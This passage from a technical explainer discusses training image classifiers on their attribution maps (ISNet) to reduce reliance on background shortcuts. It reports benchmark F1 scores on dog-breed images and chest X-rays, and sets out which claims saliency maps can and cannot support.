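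### Training a classifier on its maps

If a map shows that a classifier relies on the background, one possible remedy is to train the classifier until the map lies on the object. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, did this with a method called ISNet. During training, they compute a map for every class with layer-wise relevance propagation and use an object mask to find the part of each map that lies on the background. The training minimises

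(1 − P) · classification loss + P · map penalty

where P, a number between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the penalty. For the main part of the penalty, they ignore the signs in the map and divide its values by their average on the object. They then summarise the background values in one number, r, which gives extra weight to the highest values. At the usual setting, each r adds ln(1 + r) to the penalty before averaging. If r is 1, this is 0.69, and if r is 0.1, it is 0.10. Dividing by the average on the object prevents the network from avoiding the penalty by making the whole map fainter.

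The penalty has to cover the maps for all classes. If a circle appears in the background of every Tibetan mastiff, and the penalty only prevents the network from using the circle to raise the score for "Tibetan mastiff", the network could still use it to lower the scores for "pug" and "Pekingese" and give the same answer. Computing a map for every class makes training slower as the number of classes grows, but the trained classifier doesn't need maps or masks.

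A clean map is expected after such training, because the training rewards it. To test whether the networks' reliance on the background had also changed, Bassi and colleagues trained networks on pictures of three dog breeds, with a different geometric shape in the background for each breed. They then tested the networks on pictures with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with the shapes switched between breeds. The table gives average F1 scores (higher is better), which combine the share of a breed's pictures that a network finds with how often it is right when it names that breed.

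| Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Switched shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| GAIN (penalises Grad-CAM maps) | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| RRR (penalises gradients) | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

The ordinary network classified 192 of the 201 test pictures correctly with the familiar shapes, but only 10 when the shapes were switched. ISNet's score hardly changed, so its reliance on the shapes had disappeared along with their attribution. Its score of about 0.55 matches the 0.556 of an ordinary network that never saw the shapes in training, so ISNet's figure in the first column is lower because the task is harder without a shortcut.

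GAIN also trains on maps, but it remained almost as dependent on the shapes as the ordinary network. Training can make maps look right without changing what the network relies on, so only a test such as the one with switched shapes can show that the training worked.

Bassi and colleagues found a similar benefit with real chest X-rays. In their training data for detecting COVID-19, different diagnoses came from different hospitals, so a network could infer the diagnosis from marks outside the lungs. On X-rays from other hospitals, ISNet had an F1 score of 0.773, compared with 0.546 for the same architecture with ordinary training. For tuberculosis, ISNet did slightly worse than the ordinary network on X-rays from the training sources (0.974 against more than 0.985) but better on X-rays from elsewhere (0.738 against 0.566). We would expect this pattern if ISNet had stopped using a shortcut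 that worked only at the original hospitals.

The penalty restricts only where the evidence lies. If one hospital's X-rays have a characteristic contrast inside the lungs, ISNet can still learn to use it, just as a network can learn that dark pictures show animals. The penalty also applies to both a misleading circle and a useful correction for the light. In the example with the dog and the wall, it would push the wall's weight towards 0 and the accuracy towards 75 per cent, but a sunlit wall could no longer make a pale dog in the shade look dark.

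Such a penalty would have little effect with LICNN's maps, because it starts close to zero wherever LICNN has blanked the background.

### Uses that do not require isolation

Suppression maps can be useful whether or not they isolate the object's evidence. LICNN's maps usually peak on the named object, and the feedback network can map several animals in one picture separately. Both methods can help people find objects when they have no outlines to train on. For this purpose, a map only needs to mark the right object, regardless of the classifier's reasons.

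Maps can also reduce the number of tests an experimenter needs to run. If a picture has 49 regions, varying the colour, shape and texture of each one separately takes 147 tests. A map that singles out one region reduces that to three, but those tests will miss the cause if it lies elsewhere, as it does when the map shows the dragonfly and the cause is the shovel. It is safer to treat everything outside the marked region as a second region, which makes six tests.

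Marcinek's blurring experiment used LICNN in much this way. It worked for the golden retriever and the taxi because he also tested the areas the map had marked only faintly.

Each use supports a different kind of statement:

| Use | What the map supports | What needs another experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | "The map for 'dog' peaks on the dog." | "The classifier would recognise the dog without the lawn." |
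| Separating objects | "The maps for 'panda' and 'tiger' mark different animals." | "The panda and the tiger are why the classifier gave its answer." |
| Choosing a region to test | "The map marks the head, so we blurred the head first." | "The head raised the score for 'dog'." |
| Checking a classifier trained on its maps | "After training, the map lies on the lungs." | "The classifier no longer relies on marks outside the lungs." |
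| Looking for a property | "The map for 'banana' marks the shovel." | "The classifier answered 'banana' because the shovel is yellow." |

The statements in the middle column should always name the class, because the user may have chosen one that the classifier did not predict.
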